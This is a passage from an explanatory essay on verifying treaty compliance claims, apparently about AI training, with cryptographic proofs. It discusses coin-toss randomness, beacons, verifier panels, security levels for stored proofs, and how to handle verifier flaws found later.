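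Whoever reveals last learns the result before the other side and can refuse to continue. Blum's solution was to sign the messages and let a judge force both sides to finish. No international court is likely to do this during an inspection, but if the inspectors reveal last, the state can't see the challenge in time to withdraw its contribution. If the state has to reveal last, the treaty should count a refusal as a failed proof.

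Cleve (1986), in *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips*, proved that in any two-party coin-tossing protocol, at least one party can bias the result by quitting at the right moment. If honest parties always agree on the result and the protocol has r rounds, the possible bias is at least 1/(8r + 2). With 100 rounds, a cheater can raise the probability of one side of the coin to at least about 50.12%. In a larger group, half the members can do the same.

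This matters little for the challenges in a proof, because a state that can reject one challenge and get another at most doubles its chance of success, from 2⁻¹¹⁶ to 2⁻¹¹⁵ in the earlier example. Rejecting a draw is more useful when the random number decides which of 25 sites to inspect. If the state rejects a draw that picks a site it wants to hide, the chance of an inspection there falls from 1 in 25 to 1 in 625.

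A protocol called Unicorn gets around Cleve's limit. Everybody publishes a random number within a fixed period, and a deliberately slow calculation turns the numbers into the result. The last contributor can't finish the calculation before the period ends, so they can't tell which number would help them. Bonneau, Bünz and colleagues prove in *Good things come to those who wait* that any protocol that gets around the limit needs a slow function of this kind.

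It is hard to know how long the function would take a state with secret hardware to compute. Bonneau and colleagues mention a puzzle that its inventors expected to take 35 years to solve. Someone solved it with three years of computation on a specialized chip.

Joint tosses can also convince third states if they take part. A state that contributed its own random number knows that the challenge was unpredictable, even if all the others colluded. A state that joins the treaty later has to trust at least one participant.

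### A panel of verifiers

A treaty organization could appoint a panel to draw the challenges instead of leaving this to a single inspector or state. In one method from the research on beacons, each member splits a random number into shares and gives one to every other member, so that the panel can reconstruct the number if that member drops out.

The panel has to decide how many shares are needed to reconstruct a member's number. If any five of nine members can do it, five conspirators can read the honest members' numbers early and choose their own to steer the result. Five members could also block the draw by withholding their shares. If reconstruction takes seven members, steering the result takes seven conspirators, but three can block the draw. Bonneau and colleagues note that reading the numbers early leaves no public evidence, whereas everyone can see that a draw has failed and who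 withheld shares. A panel for treaty proofs should therefore probably set a higher threshold, even if more draws are blocked.

| Source of challenges | Whom it can convince | Can the prover retry? | Main weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| hash function | anyone, at any time | yes, in secret | incomplete hashing, prepared circuits |
| live inspectors | the inspectors and those who trust them | only by breaking off in view | collusion, predictable randomness |
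| one public beacon | anyone who trusts the operator | yes, if it can register several commitments or choose the pulse | advance knowledge of pulses |
| several beacons | anyone who trusts one operator | as above, or if an operator withholds a pulse | missing pulses |
| joint coin toss | states that contributed | yes, if it can quit without penalty | the last party to reveal |
| panel | anyone who trusts enough members | yes, if members block a draw for it | a coalition above the threshold |

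### Why states would still want stored proofs

None of these methods is as convenient as a stored proof. A small state can use one to check a large state without sending anyone, and a government that takes office in ten years can check the same proof again with better software. Nobody has to trust an inspector who was alone with the prover and might have taken a bribe. The verifier asks no questions, so it can't use them to extract a secret.

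A stored proof is also easier to investigate than a live challenge. If someone later suspects that the hashing was incomplete, experts from every country can examine the same proof and code. A backdoor in an inspector's random-number generator is harder to detect afterward, because the numbers it produced may look random.

Complete hashing would have stopped most of the forgeries against real systems. The attacks that work despite it need a circuit or program prepared by the forger. A treaty can deal with both kinds of attack, so the record is less discouraging than a list of attacks suggests.

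### Rules for accepting a stored proof

Inspectors should generate the statement themselves by compiling the circuit from source code they have read and filling in the public inputs from their own records. This follows from the second theorem of Khovratovich and colleagues, since testing a finished circuit can't show whether the state has prepared it for a forgery.

The inspectors could also add a live step by issuing a random number after the state has filed its figures and commitments. The state would then include this number in every hash. C* and the related circuits compute their challenge from values that the state fixed earlier, so they would get the wrong challenge unless the state could later feed the number into the circuit. This is an inference from how the published attacks work, and no general security proof supports it. The number also doesn't protect values that the hash leaves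 out.

To catch such mistakes, at least two teams should write verifiers independently, and a proof should count only if all of them accept it. If one team's verifier hashes a value and another's doesn't, they compute different challenges and one of them rejects even an honest proof, so the mistake would show up in the first joint test. But two teams that copied the hashing instructions from the original Bulletproofs paper would both have made its mistake. Each team should therefore use the verifier's equations to work out what to hash.

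The security level for stored proofs has to allow for years of secret searching. A live system with an error of 2⁻⁴⁰ gives a cheater about one chance in a trillion per visible attempt. If the same system produced stored proofs, a state computing 10²¹ hashes per second could expect to forge one in about a nanosecond. Over 30 years, such a state could compute about 2¹⁰⁰ hashes. Under the better of the two bounds given earlier, an error of 2⁻¹²⁸ would leave it a 2⁻²⁸ chance of forging a proof, or one in 268 million. Limiting the chance to one in a trillion would take an error of about 2⁻¹⁴⁰. Parties relying on stored proofs should also require a bound for the non-interactive version, because the risk can be much higher than the interactive error when there are many rounds.

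Any party should be able to suspend a proof system after a credible report of a flaw, without showing that anyone has exploited it. The Solana Foundation reports that engineers switched off confidential transfers a day after learning of the second bug, although they knew of no attack. A treaty can't copy this exactly, because a state might report a flaw whenever its own proof was due. Suspension should therefore move the parties to live exchanges until the repaired system is ready, instead of releasing them from verification.

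### When a flaw turns up later

Repairing the software protects new proofs but leaves old ones in doubt. A treaty organization that had relied on a flawed verifier for two years, as users of SnarkJS did, would have an archive of proofs the verifier had accepted and no direct way to tell which had been produced honestly.

Some forgeries can be detected in stored proofs. The forged wallet proofs in TSSHOCK, for example, contain a number whose bytes repeat around a marker, which almost never happens by chance, so a search of old files would find them. Other forgeries, like those possible on Dusk, look the same as honest proofs.

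A proof's date can also help. If researchers break a hash function in 2035, a proof that the state demonstrably filed in 2027 still has some value, because forging it would have required knowing about the break eight years earlier. Recording a hash of every proof with a public timestamp would preserve this evidence and require very few resources.

For the rest, the state would have to prove its claim again with the repaired system. The new proof should use the old commitments, as long as the flaw didn't affect the commitment scheme. An honest state can do this because it has the data behind them, but a state that solved for a hash of nonexistent training data can't, so a second round of proofs could expose earlier cheating.

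But an honest state can do it only if it has kept the witness. For a model with a trillion weights at two bytes each, saving the weights once takes two terabytes, and saving them at each of 100,000 steps would take 200 petabytes. A state could save them occasionally and recompute the steps in between, but only if it can repeat the training exactly. It might also have lost some of the data or deleted it for legal reasons.

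Failing to prove a claim again is therefore weaker evidence of cheating than it looks. Suppose that 1,000 declarations include 100 false ones, and that 20 of the cheaters knew about the flaw and forged proofs. The archive then holds 920 valid proofs, 900 of them from honest states. If 5% of the honest states have lost their data, 45 honest states and 20 cheaters will fail to produce new proofs. More than two-thirds of the failures would come from honest states, even though every cheater failed. These numbers are invented, but most failures will be honest whenever cheating is much rarer than data loss.

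A failed second proof should lead to an inspection or a comparison with other evidence before anyone makes an accusation. When the flaw becomes public, the proofs that honest states paid for no longer serve as evidence, and those states must pay to replace them. Sharing that cost among the parties would make states less reluctant to report flaws.

The treaty should also specify how long states must keep their data. Blum's protocol for the divorced couple gave the parties five years to go to court, because the secret behind one party's public number might not stay secret for longer and because it would be unreasonable to make people keep their correspondence forever. Both reasons apply to treaty proofs. After the period ends, a state that can't replace an old proof should lose the benefit of that proof, but the missing data should not count against the state.
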